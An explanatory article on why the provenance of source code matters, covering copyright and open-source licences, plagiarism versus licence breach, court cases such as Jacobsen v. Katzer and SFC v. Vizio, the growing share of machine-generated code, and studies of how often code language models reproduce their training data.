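# Why the provenance of source code matters: copyright, licence violations and machine-generated code

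## What is code provenance, and who needs it?

Code provenance is the record of where a piece of source code came from: the text it derives from, its author, its licence, and the tool or process that produced it. Source code is the text programmers write, in a language such as Python or C, before a computer translates it into instructions and runs it. Anyone who can read it can copy it, and programmers often do. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files in the public code they gathered to train a language model were exact duplicates.

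Most projects keep their code in a repository, a folder of files and the history of every change to them. GitHub is the largest site that hosts repositories. Each recorded change is a commit, with a date, a short message and a named author. Contributors usually offer their commits to a project as a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. The history is a good record of who added a line to the repository, but it often doesn't show where the line came from. If a programmer pastes in forty lines from somewhere else, the history lists that programmer as their author.

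Pasting a fragment is the oldest way to reuse code. A programmer can also import a package, which is a bundle of code published under a name and version number. The package becomes a dependency of the program, and the project lists its dependencies in a file, so anyone can look up the package's authors and licence. Increasingly, programmers ask a language model for code, either in a chat window or through a coding agent, which is a model that edits files, runs programs and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Of these methods, only importing automatically records where the code came from.

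### Four meanings of the word

The provenance of code can mean which text it derives from, who wrote it, under what licence, or with what tool. Researchers tend to use the word for just one of these. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) use it for searching a known collection for files from which a generated fragment may derive. They distinguish this from identifying the author and from judging whether the reuse was plagiarism, which depends on context and norms as well as similarity. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) uses the word to cover whether a person or a model wrote a snippet, and which model.

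A copy of some code can easily keep some of the four and lose others, as an invented example shows. Ana writes a 20-line Python function that converts a duration such as "1h30m" to seconds. She publishes it under the GPL, a licence with fairly demanding conditions, and puts her name and the licence in a comment at the top. Ben pastes the function into his own project. He keeps Ana's name and a link to her file but drops the licence line, and the licence file in his repository is the much looser MIT licence. Anyone who reads Ben's copy can find the source text and the author, but will think the function is under the MIT licence.

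Chloe copies the function from Ben and replaces the comment with a link to his project. Her readers can still trace the function as long as Ben's project stays online. But Ana's name is no longer in the file, and the commit history lists Chloe as the author.

Some years later, a company trains a model on public repositories, including these three. Dev asks the model for a function that parses durations, and it produces Ana's 20 lines with new variable names. Dev accepts them, and the editor adds a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, that names the model as co-author. The commit now records the tool but not the source text, author or licence. If Dev had switched the trailer off, the commit would not have recorded the tool either. A search of public code might still find Ana's file, which could restore her name and licence, but it could not show whether Dev had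 pasted the function by hand or received it from a model.

An honest "made with AI" label may still not show how much of a file a model wrote. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, distinguish AI-generated code, all of which a model produced, from AI-involved code, which mixes a model's edits with a person's. They found 19,816 files whose comments credited a tool such as ChatGPT, and then had to check each comment to work out whether the credit covered one function or the whole file. The broader term "machine-generated code" covers any code whose text a model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards.

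### Copyright and licences

In nearly every country, code is copyrighted automatically when the author writes it down, without registration or a notice. If an employee writes the code as part of the job, the employer usually owns the copyright. Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular text and to some extent its structure. It does not cover the idea, the method or what the program does, so Dev could read a description of Ana's function and lawfully write another one that behaves identically. If there are only a few sensible ways to write something, copyright may give the text little or no protection, so some short functions are protected and others are not. Code that is protected can't be reused without permission, apart from exceptions such as fair use in the United States. Others therefore have no general permission to redistribute code posted on a public website without a licence.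 A licence gives permission with conditions, and a person who copies outside those conditions may be infringing.

An open-source licence grants that permission to everybody. The MIT licence is fewer than 200 words long. Its only condition is that anyone who redistributes the code, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. They may sell the program and keep their own changes secret, which makes the licence permissive. The GPL, or GNU General Public License, is a copyleft licence. Anyone who distributes a program based on GPL code must keep the notices, mark the changes, make the full source code available and release the whole derivative work under the GPL. These duties begin with distribution, so a company that runs its modified version only on its own machines does not have to share the source code.

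This is why Ben's slip matters more than Chloe's to a company that builds closed software. Its engineers might see "MIT" on Ben's copy, ship the function in a product and believe that a credit line was enough. But the MIT licence also depends on provenance, because nobody can reproduce a notice without knowing whose it is. That information often disappears even when the first publisher did everything properly. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licence notices across training datasets, models and applications, found that most derived models omitted the dataset owner's notice even where the dataset had a well-formed one. Losses were greatest when developers built models into applications.

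### How a model learns from code

A code model is trained on a very large amount of text. For the model in *Seed-Coder* (2025), this text consisted of single files, whole repositories, commits with their messages, and web pages that contain code. Software splits the text into tokens, short pieces such as a word or a bracket. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the sum over all tokens of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that followed.

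What remains at the end is the weights. A single file has shifted a great many of them very slightly, and so has every other file, and nowhere among them is there a field for the author or the licence. When Dev asks for a function, the model builds it token by token from its probabilities. It opens no file, so it has no address to pass on. It may still reproduce a file that it has memorised, and to Dev that output looks like any other. (A coding agent that searches the web while it works is a different matter: it handles real files, and its operator could log them.)

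Developers also remove much of the labelling before or during training, for sensible engineering reasons. Huang and colleagues found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of code files and deleted them as repetitive and irrelevant to coding. Where several files were identical, they kept the copy with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and the latest commit. This rule can keep a popular copy and discard the author's original. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained on commit histories but masked the authors, dates and commit identifiers from the loss. Masking multiplies the loss terms for those tokens by zero, so the model still receives them as context but isn't trained to produce them.

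Some developers keep more provenance information. *Common Corpus* (2025), a public training set, links each piece of code to its original on GitHub. Its team, like NVIDIA's, kept only permissively licensed code. The links help anyone who searches the dataset, but training does not preserve them in a model's weights. Filtering by licence also offers limited protection, because permissive licences still require the notice that the model will not supply, and a filter that relies on repository labels would let through Ben's copy of Ana's GPL function.

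### Degrees of copying

Programmers call two similar fragments code clones and classify them by how they differ. The examples below all start from one line of Ana's function, `total = hours * 3600 + minutes * 60`.

| Clone type | What differs from the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Only layout and comments | `total = hours*3600 + minutes*60  # in seconds` |
| Type 2 | Names, literal values or types as well | `secs = h * 3600 + m * 60` |
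| Type 3 | Some statements added, removed or changed | `total = hours * 3600 + minutes * 60; print(total)` |
| Type 4 | The text as a whole, with the same behaviour | `total = (hours * 60 + minutes) * 60` |

Dev's function is a Type 2 clone of Ana's. Gurioli and colleagues restrict their search for sources to Types 1 and 2 because a looser resemblance may not have a single source. The model may have transformed one file or generalised over many. That seems right, and it limits what a provenance record can be expected to show. It may be impossible, even in principle, to say which text a Type 4 clone came from. The source of such a clone also matters less in copyright law, since shared behaviour alone is not infringement.

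### How much new code comes from machines

In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub began as a coding agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports this figure from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on activity on its site. GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so it treats the figure as a minimum. The figure is a poor guide to the share of code that agents wrote, because a one-line change counts as much as a thousand-line one, and a maintainer may rewrite or reject the draft.

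Counts of commits give far lower figures. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, checked 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages for markers such as an agent named as the author or a trailer that credits an AI tool. The share of commits with a marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and ten repositories supplied about two fifths of all the marked commits. Established packages may well take less machine-generated code than GitHub as a whole, where anyone can start a project, but unmarked use of AI tools also explains part of the gap. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 28,909 projects that had settings files for the coding tool Cursor but no trace of it in their commits. They also combined several kinds of evidence to identify 850,157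 commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code. The usual method, searching for the tool's own account as author, found only 3.3% of those.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, got around missing labels by examining the code itself. They started with Python functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They trained a classifier on these pairs. Given a random human-written function and a random machine-written one, it rates the second as more likely to be machine-written about 96% of the time. Applied to GitHub, the classifier estimated that machines wrote 30.1% of Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, compared with 11.7% in China. Of these figures, this one comes closest to measuring a share of code,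 but it is also the oldest, and it covers only Python. The present share is probably higher, because the estimate predates most of the growth in agents that GitHub has recorded.

### Who wants the record

Authors like Ana want credit, and those who choose a copyleft licence also want others to follow its terms. It makes little difference to them which tool copied their code. People who receive a program need to know its licence, because it determines what they may do with the software. The GPL entitles them to the source code, but that right is no use to someone who doesn't know the GPL applies. Companies check licences before they ship a product, and a buyer's lawyers may check them again when the company is for sale.

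A teacher who marks programming assignments wants to know who did the work and with what help. The licence matters little here, because a student who hands in someone else's MIT-licensed code with the notice intact has met its terms but may have learned nothing.

A security team most needs to know what source text the code was copied from. If someone discovers a flaw in Ana's function, the team has to find Ben's, Chloe's and Dev's copies, and a list of dependencies will show none of them. Knowing what tool, if any, generated the code can also help. Rashidi argues that reviewers who know a change is machine-generated can send it to the checks that such code most often fails.

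Courts need the most complete record, with dates. A claimant in a copyright case has to show ownership and copying. Writing the same thing independently is a defence, so resemblance alone may not prove copying. Ana's commit history can establish that her version came first. If Ben had denied copying, evidence that he had visited her repository would count against him. Dev never visited it, and the evidence connecting the two functions is in a model's training data, which the model's developer may not have published.

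## When is copying code plagiarism, and when does it break a licence?

Ana might object to the copies of her function for any of three reasons. Claiming credit for her work is plagiarism. Copying it without any permission is copyright infringement. Relying on the permission she gave in the GPL while ignoring its conditions is a breach of the licence. Programmers tend to call all three "stealing code", but the remedies differ, and so do the people entitled to complain.

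Plagiarism misleads somebody about who did the work. The author may be a victim, but so is the teacher who marks the work or the employer who hires because of it, so the author's consent does not excuse it. A student who hands in a friend's program with the friend's permission has plagiarised it but has not infringed copyright. Universities and employers punish plagiarism under their own rules, but it often isn't illegal. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had re-edited a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own product. The US Supreme Court held that failing to credit the original makers did not violate federal trademark law. French law is stricter and gives programmers a right to be named as authors.

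Infringement wrongs the copyright holder, and giving credit is no defence. Good faith is no defence in US law either. Chloe had every reason to think the function was under the MIT licence, but she still copied it outside the terms Ana had set. Her innocence might reduce the damages.

Breaching a licence can also be infringement, if the permission depends on the condition that the copier ignored. Version 2 of the GPL, for instance, ends automatically for anyone who violates it, so whatever that person distributes afterwards goes out without permission. Here is an example of each combination:

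| Legal position | The copier gives credit | The copier claims the work |
|---|---|---|
| The copying is lawful | A company uses an MIT-licensed function and keeps the notice: no wrong | A student hands in a routine from SQLite, a database program whose authors gave it to the public domain, as original work: plagiarism only |
| There is no licence | A developer republishes a file from an unlicensed repository under its author's name: infringement only | An engineer publishes a former employer's private code under the engineer's own name: plagiarism and infringement |
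| There is a licence, but the copier ignores its conditions | Ben republishes Ana's GPL function under the MIT licence, with her name on it: breach only | A vendor strips the names and notices from MIT-licensed files and sells them as its own work: plagiarism and breach |

An uncredited copy counts as a claim of authorship if people expect uncredited code to be original. A marker assumes that a student wrote any code that has no citation, whereas colleagues of an engineer at a bank expect some of the engineer's code to be borrowed. The same uncredited snippet can therefore be misconduct in a course and routine at work, although copyright law treats it much the same way in both.

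### Why authors who charge nothing want credit

Most people who give code away still ask for something in return, most commonly to be named. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2002) argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that programmers contribute partly to show their skill to peers and future employers. That only works if their names stay on the code. Creative Commons, which writes free licences mainly for text and images, reported in 2004 that 97–98% of people who chose one of its licences required attribution, and it then made attribution a standard term.

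Credit also gives the author some control over what happens to the code. With a name and a link, users can find the maintained version, report faults and get corrections. For copyleft authors, the licence notice also keeps later versions of the code shared. Ben's copy kept Ana's name but still defeated her purpose, because anyone who finds the function there and improves it will see no reason to share the improvement.

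The opposing view is that programmers have always learned by reading and reusing each other's code, and that nobody owns most of what they reuse, just as no one credits a textbook for a loop. A large program may contain thousands of borrowed fragments, and a list of their sources might be longer than some of the fragments and interest almost no one. Some programmers agree, and publish their code under licences such as 0BSD, which don't require copies to include the copyright notice.

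Copyright law leaves some short functions unprotected, but obvious code is not always safe to copy. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed copyright in rangeCheck, a nine-line function that tests whether a range of positions fits inside a list. The judge, who programmed as a hobby, remarked that he had written similar code a hundred times. An appeals court upheld the finding in 2014. The two companies had agreed on zero damages, which seems about right, since any competent programmer could replace the nine lines in minutes.

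In late 2015, the owner of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, proposed to put future code snippets under the MIT licence and to waive the usual notice unless someone asked for credit. Users objected, and the company shelved the plan. The craft argument is convincing for idioms and for fragments that anyone would write the same way, but much weaker for a whole function that took its author an evening to get right. A person who finds forty lines of code on a web page may not know which kind they are.

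### How often people copy

Programming courses have looked for copied code the longest. Bidgood and Merrill (2017) reported in the *New York Times* article *As Computer Coding Classes Swell, So Does Cheating* that staff had flagged as many as 20% of the students in one Stanford course for possible cheating. A Berkeley teacher estimated that about 100 of roughly 700 students in one class had broken the rules. These figures come from courses that had a problem, and a flag is only a suspicion, because students who solve the same small exercise after the same lectures will produce similar programs without copying.

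Pierce and Zilles (2017), in *Investigating Student Plagiarism Patterns and Correlations to Grades*, compared submissions for four assignments over six semesters of a large data structures course. Most of the plagiarised work they identified was copied from students in earlier semesters, so a teacher who compared only the current class would have missed it. Most plagiarists copied on only one of the four assignments. They scored above average on the assignment they copied, but their final grades were lower in that course and in a related later one. This doesn't show that copying harmed their learning, because weaker students may be more likely to copy, though copying is unlikely to have helped.

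The saved versions of a program can reveal copying that the final version hides. *TMOSS* (Yan, McKeown and colleagues, 2018) compared the intermediate versions that students had saved as they worked. In three runs of a course, this identified almost twice as many excessive collaborators as comparing final submissions did. Some students had evidently started from another person's code and edited it until the two looked less alike. The students identified this way spent less time on the work and did worse in exams. Students can now get a program from a language model, with no classmate's copy to match it against, and teachers who try to spot such programs by their style risk accusing innocent students.

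Outside the classroom, the best evidence comes from Stack Overflow. Its contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires adaptations to be shared under the same or a compatible licence. Baltes and Diehl (2019), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, searched public Java projects for non-trivial snippets from the site. They used three methods because each misses some copies and produces some false matches. They estimated that programmers credited at most a quarter of the snippets they copied, and that at most 1.8% of the repositories containing such code used it in a way compatible with the licence. The second figure is much lower because a link to the answer gives the required credit but doesn't make the project's own licence compatible.

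Baltes and Diehl also surveyed developers. Almost half admitted to copying code from the site without attribution, and about two thirds did not know what licence applied. Ignorance seems to explain much of the copying, but the number who admitted to it is also some evidence that copying without attribution is normal practice in programming.

A match between a project and a Stack Overflow answer does not show which came first. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues, 2019) compared 72,365 Java snippets with 111 open-source projects and found strong evidence that contributors had copied 153 of the matching fragments from a project to the site. It also surveyed 201 of the site's highly rated answerers, 69% of whom said they never checked whether code they posted conflicted with the site's licence. Someone who copies an answer and credits its contributor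 may therefore still credit the wrong person and rely on a licence that the contributor had no right to grant.

### Audits of software and AI models

Black Duck (2026) examined more than 900 commercial codebases for its yearly *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* and found licence conflicts in 68% of them, up from 56% in the previous edition. A conflict here means that a component's licence appears incompatible with the way the product uses or distributes it. This is a reason for a lawyer to look, and some of the conflicts will turn out to be harmless. Black Duck sells scanning tools and audits that find such conflicts, so it has an interest in a high number. The sample is also not random, since many of the audits take place because one company is about to buy another.

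An AI application may also depend on a model, which depends on a dataset or another model, each with its own licence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced these chains in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They searched GitHub for Python code that loads models from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models and datasets, and used each model's own description to identify its base models and training data. Across 12,180 repositories, 3,988 models and 708 datasets, they flagged licence conflicts in 35,726 of 68,778 chains, or 52%.

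To do this, they reduced each licence to a list of terms marked "can", "cannot" or "must", and compared each licence with the next one in the chain. A conflict arises when the later licence is looser than the earlier one. For example, a developer could repeat Ben's mistake with a model instead of a function, by building an application on a model whose licence forbids commercial use and releasing it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A user of the application may then believe they have a permission that the model's owner never gave.

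But the rule also flags many cases that few lawyers would worry about. In at least half of the conflicts between an application and a model, one of them had no declared licence. In nearly a quarter, one was under MIT and the other under Apache 2.0, permissive licences that developers often combine. A repository that contains only an instruction to download a model may not be distributing that model. Wang and colleagues call their result consistent with an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, which found incompatible licences in 72.91% of 1,846 GitHub projects. But they took their comparison rules from that study, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

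Developers' replies are a better guide. Wang's team reported 60 conflicts to active and popular projects, choosing cases that a change of licence or a clarification could resolve. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40. Six of the 11 involved licences written for AI models, such as Meta's for Llama 2, which restrict how people may use the model. Developers therefore confirmed just over half of the reports they answered, even though the team had chosen clear cases. The true rate of breach across all the chains is probably well below 52%, though nobody has measured it.

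Few developers seem to look for licence conflicts. Of 337 licence discussions that the researchers read on GitHub, 195 were about adding a licence where there was none, and only 4 were about a conflict between licences.

### How courts enforce a licence

For years it was unclear whether a court would enforce a free licence. If the terms were only promises, breaking them would be a breach of contract. The usual remedy for that is money to cover the loss, and an author who charges nothing has trouble proving a loss.

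*Jacobsen v. Katzer* largely settled the point in the United States. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a competing program, copied files from the project that describe the settings of the chips in model trains. The project's licence, the Artistic License, allowed this on condition that the copier kept the notices and described any changes. The company's version omitted the authors' names, the copyright notices and the reference to the licence, and did not explain how the files had changed.

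The trial court refused an injunction in 2007, reasoning that the licence was broad and that failing to give attribution could only be a breach of contract. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence granted permission "provided that" the copier did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Anyone who copies without meeting that condition has no permission and so infringes copyright. The court also rejected the idea that free software involves no economic interest worth protecting, noting that the rewards of releasing it include reputation and improvements from other users.

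On appeal, Jacobsen did not have to prove where the files came from, because Katzer admitted that the company had copied them and did not dispute who owned the copyright. When the case returned to the trial court, the parties argued over whether the files were original enough to protect, since much of their content came from chip manufacturers. The judge found in 2009 that they were. The parties settled in February 2010, almost four years after Jacobsen sued, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop using the files.

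French courts took longer to reach a similar position. Entr'ouvert, a small software cooperative, publishes Lasso, a library that lets people log in once and use several websites. It offers Lasso under the GPL and sells a commercial licence to customers who don't want the GPL's conditions. The telecoms company Orange built Lasso into an identity system it supplied for a French government portal, without meeting those conditions. Entr'ouvert sued in 2011. Courts in Paris held in 2019 and 2021 that a party to a licence could sue only for breach of contract, because French law does not let a claimant choose another kind of claim when a contract covers the matter.

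In *IT Development v. Free Mobile* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that copyright holders must keep the protections of EU law when someone breaks a software licence. France's highest civil court applied this ruling in 2022 and sent Entr'ouvert's case against Orange back. In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found Orange liable for infringement and awarded sums including €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm. Entr'ouvert had to show that the Lasso library reflected its developers' own creative choices, which is the French test of originality, and that Orange's system was built on Lasso rather than merely running beside it. The commercial licence probably helped Entr'ouvert's claim for damages, since it set a price for the use Orange had made of the library without paying.

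In both cases the claimant owned the copyright. The question in *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* is whether someone who merely bought the product can enforce the GPL. Vizio makes smart televisions that run on Linux, BusyBox (a compact set of standard system tools) and other copyleft programs (FOSS Force, 2025). In *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, Kühn (2026) counts more than a dozen such packages. Kühn works for the Conservancy, a US non-profit that promotes free software.

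Software Freedom Conservancy first heard complaints about Vizio in 2012, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk by its director of compliance. In 2018 the Conservancy bought a Vizio television and found that it contained Linux and other copyleft programs but came with neither the source code nor an offer to supply it. The Conservancy wrote to Vizio that August. PPC Land, in *The Vizio open source trial*, counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the source. The Conservancy sued in October 2021. According to its history of the case, it asked the court to order delivery of the complete source code and did not ask for money.

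Vizio argued that this was really a copyright claim, which only a copyright holder could bring. A federal judge rejected the argument in 2022 and returned the case to a California state court. Copyright lets an owner forbid copying, but it doesn't give anyone a right to receive source code, so a demand for the code has to be based on a contract.

*When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the two contracts that the Conservancy relies on. One is the GPL. The Conservancy is not a party to it, but says that it was meant to benefit buyers, among others. The other is a direct agreement. A menu on the television offered the source code on request, and a Conservancy employee says he accepted the offer through customer support. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy had not mentioned a direct contract until shortly before trial. On 4 December 2025 Judge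 Sandy Leal was inclined to accept the direct contract anyway, as the Conservancy reported in *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). That ruling never became final, and in February 2026 she sent both theories to trial because the parties disagreed about what the licence was intended to do and about who had asked for the code and when.

The Orange County Superior Court has sided with Vizio on one point. Its *Minute Order* (2025) of 23 December held that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige the company to ensure that people can reinstall modified software on a television and the set will still work properly. The licence does require "the scripts used to control compilation and installation", but the judge read this as a requirement meant to help people reuse the code in other programs. The Conservancy replied, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under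 Copyleft* (2025), that it had never taken the position she rejected. Yet the judge had some reason to think the point was in dispute, because the order quotes one of the Conservancy's written answers, which asked for files that a skilled person could install on the same device "such that all features of the original program are retained". Her ruling leaves the duty to supply source code intact, but makes it less useful to owners who want to change how their own televisions behave.

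The trial has been delayed repeatedly. The court took it off the calendar in January 2026 because another jury trial had overrun, and later set it for 10 August. On 4 December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026". After more than five years, no court has decided whether a buyer can demand the source code.

The Conservancy has to connect the programs on the television to the GPL, prove that a contract entitled it to the code, and show that what Vizio supplied was incomplete. It does not have to prove that it wrote any of the code. Showing that the code was incomplete is partly a question of provenance, because it depends on whether the source code corresponds to the program on the device. In principle an engineer can compile the source and compare the result with the installed program, but small differences in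 tools and settings can change the output, and missing files may prevent compilation. Another test would be to run the compiled program on the television, but Vizio's sets accept only software signed with the company's cryptographic keys. *TV Software*, from heise online, asks how buyers of such a locked device could ever find out whether they had received the right code.

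## How often do language models reproduce their training code?

Dev never opened Ana's repository, so whether his function is a copy of hers depends on whether the model memorised her code during training. A model has memorised a training example if it can reproduce that example. Researchers have measured rates of reproduction from about one suggestion in 11,000 to about one generated program in six. Some models reproduce far more than others, but much of the range comes from what each team counted, how it prompted the model and how close a match it required.

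### Verbatim, near-verbatim and functional memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the beginning of a file from its training data, called the prefix, and comparing the model's continuation with the real one. If the two are identical, the memorisation is verbatim. Near-verbatim memorisation allows small differences, and the threshold varies between studies. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) requires a score of at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between short runs of tokens on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) requires a score above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code and the way data moves through it.

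Functional memorisation occurs when a model reproduces a training example's specific logic in different text. Suppose a model is trained on Ana's function, which converts durations to seconds and arbitrarily treats a bare "90" as minutes. The model later gives Dev a function with different names and another kind of loop. Dev's function converts "1h30m" to 5,400 seconds, as any correct version would, but it also reads "90" as minutes. A text comparison would find little similarity, but running both functions on the same inputs would show that they agree even where Ana could easily have chosen differently.

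A prefix test shows what a model can reproduce, which is usually more than its users receive. Someone who has the first half of a file is more likely to get the second half than someone who only describes what the code should do. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested this on fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In one experiment, the researchers could extract 68.9% of the fine-tuning samples with a 150-token prefix and 81.5% with a 250-token prefix.

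### Why models memorise some code and not the rest

Language models are more likely to reproduce code that occurs many times in their training data, because each copy shifts the weights slightly in the same direction. GitHub (2021) found that Copilot, its coding assistant, had reproduced 41 distinctive passages from public code. Each passage appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had occurred more than 700,000 times in its training data.

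Even a few copies can make code easier to extract after fine-tuning, where the dataset is small. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, the extraction rate was 23.7% for samples with one duplicate and 45.1% for samples with two. Training for several passes over the same data also repeats each example. Catal and colleagues followed one model through six passes and found that it memorised some snippets and lost others before the memorised set stabilised. Across their models, frequent snippets and simple ones were the most likely to be memorised.

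Larger models generally memorise more, as Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) reported in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*. Meeus and colleagues found 20–70% more functional memorisation in the 32-billion-weight version of the open model OLMo-3 than in the 7-billion-weight version, which was trained on the same data. Fine-tuning may be an exception. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* found that smaller models reproduced more of their fine-tuning data than larger ones.

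How often a model reproduces its training code also depends on the prompt. Copilot did so mostly near the top of a file, where it had little context and so produced commonly used code. But specific context can also lead a model to reproduce a particular source. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 70,000 implementations of existing methods, and its output was closer to the originals when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code.

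### Why a match does not prove copying

Much ordinary code has only a few natural forms, and a model can arrive at them as independently as a programmer can. One of Copilot's matches with its training data was a routine that used BeautifulSoup, a popular package for reading web pages, to extract a list from a Wikipedia page. The matching lines were just the usual way to use the package. GitHub compared them to the sentence "I'm taking out the trash", which people often say without quoting anybody.

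In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the open model WizardCoder complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 that were almost certainly absent from it. Completions of the functions in the training data were closer to the originals on average, but some completions of the other functions also had very high similarity scores, occasionally a perfect 1. A text match alone was therefore not enough to distinguish copying from coincidence, at least for short and simple functions.

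A counterfactual test compares the model under test, T, with a reference model, R, that is identical except that its developers left function *x* out of the training data. Both models receive the same prompt. If T reproduces *x* and R does not, T most likely learned it from the copy in its training data. If both reproduce it, *x* may be what any competent model would write.

Almost nobody can afford to train a large model twice to test one function, so Meeus and colleagues used an earlier saved version of the same model as R, from before the developers added the data in question. OLMo-3-32B produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but the earlier version had already done so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions passed the counterfactual test, about a third of what a plain text comparison would have counted as memorised.

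The correction can also hide real memorisation. If R had trained on Ben's and Chloe's copies but not on Ana's original, it might reproduce the function just as well as T, and T's memorisation would be mistaken for general ability. Memorisation is therefore hardest to detect this way in widely copied code, which models memorise most readily.

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't build a counterfactual for most commercial models. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tried a substitute on eight open models. They altered a prompt in steps too small to mislead a person and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. A sharp drop suggests that the model relied on exact wording from its training data. However, as the researchers acknowledge, it can also mean that the model never learned to solve the problem well, so the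 method can't prove memorization.

### Measurements from 2021 to 2025

GitHub's study of Copilot is the best early evidence about ordinary use. Nearly 300 employees used the tool in their daily work, and it made 453,780 suggestions for Python code over 396 "user weeks" (one person using it in one calendar week). A program searched the training data for overlaps of at least 60 "words", counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word, and flagged 473 suggestions. Removing repeats left 185. The researcher sorted these by hand and set aside 144 as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or code with only one obvious form. The other 41 were recitations, about one for every ten user weeks.

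That rate is low, but GitHub was studying its own product and used judgement to sort the matches. It published them so that others could sort them differently. The search excluded passages shorter than 60 words and could not find code that Copilot had reworded. The 2021 version of Copilot was also much weaker than today's and completed a few lines at a time.

Later researchers deliberately tried to make models reproduce their training code. In 2023, Yu, Wu and colleagues built *CodeIPPrompt*, a set of prompts made from licensed code, and obtained close copies from every model they tried. Xu and colleagues objected that it treated any reproduction of licensed code as a violation, although open-source licences permit reuse on conditions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recovered 47% of their test samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, but they had chosen samples that looked extractable, so the figure isn't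 a share of the training data. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that 81% of the top 100 outputs from the model StarCoder were copied from GitHub, as Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) recount in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*. This figure also describes a selected set, not all of the model's output. These models reproduced licence notices more often than any other text.

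Colombo and colleagues measured how similar ChatGPT's code was to existing copyleft code. The average similarity to the original exceeded 0.70 for 1.48% of the methods, and the maximum similarity did so for 3.35%. They had no reference model, so some of these matches may be coincidences.

*LiCoEval*, which Xu and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, dealt with coincidence by setting a demanding standard. Some courts infer copying when two works are so alike that independent creation is not believable, which US lawyers call "striking similarity". To approximate this, the researchers required all of the following:

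- The original function has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

Only 24 of the 10,000 functions from WizardCoder's training data met the standard, and none of the 10,000 from outside it did. In a second round with two models, 33 completions met it, all of them for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared each completion with the original function, without knowing where the code came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 pairs. The standard therefore produces few false accusations, but it probably misses many copies, including any from which the model dropped the comments.

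Xu's team then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions that many projects had reused. Each prompt contained the file's opening comments, its imports and global variables, and the function's name, inputs and written description. The share of strikingly similar completions ranged from 0% to 2.17%. For the three models that were best at programming, it was 0.88% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The functions were also unusually likely to be memorised, since the median one came from a file that 54 projects had used.

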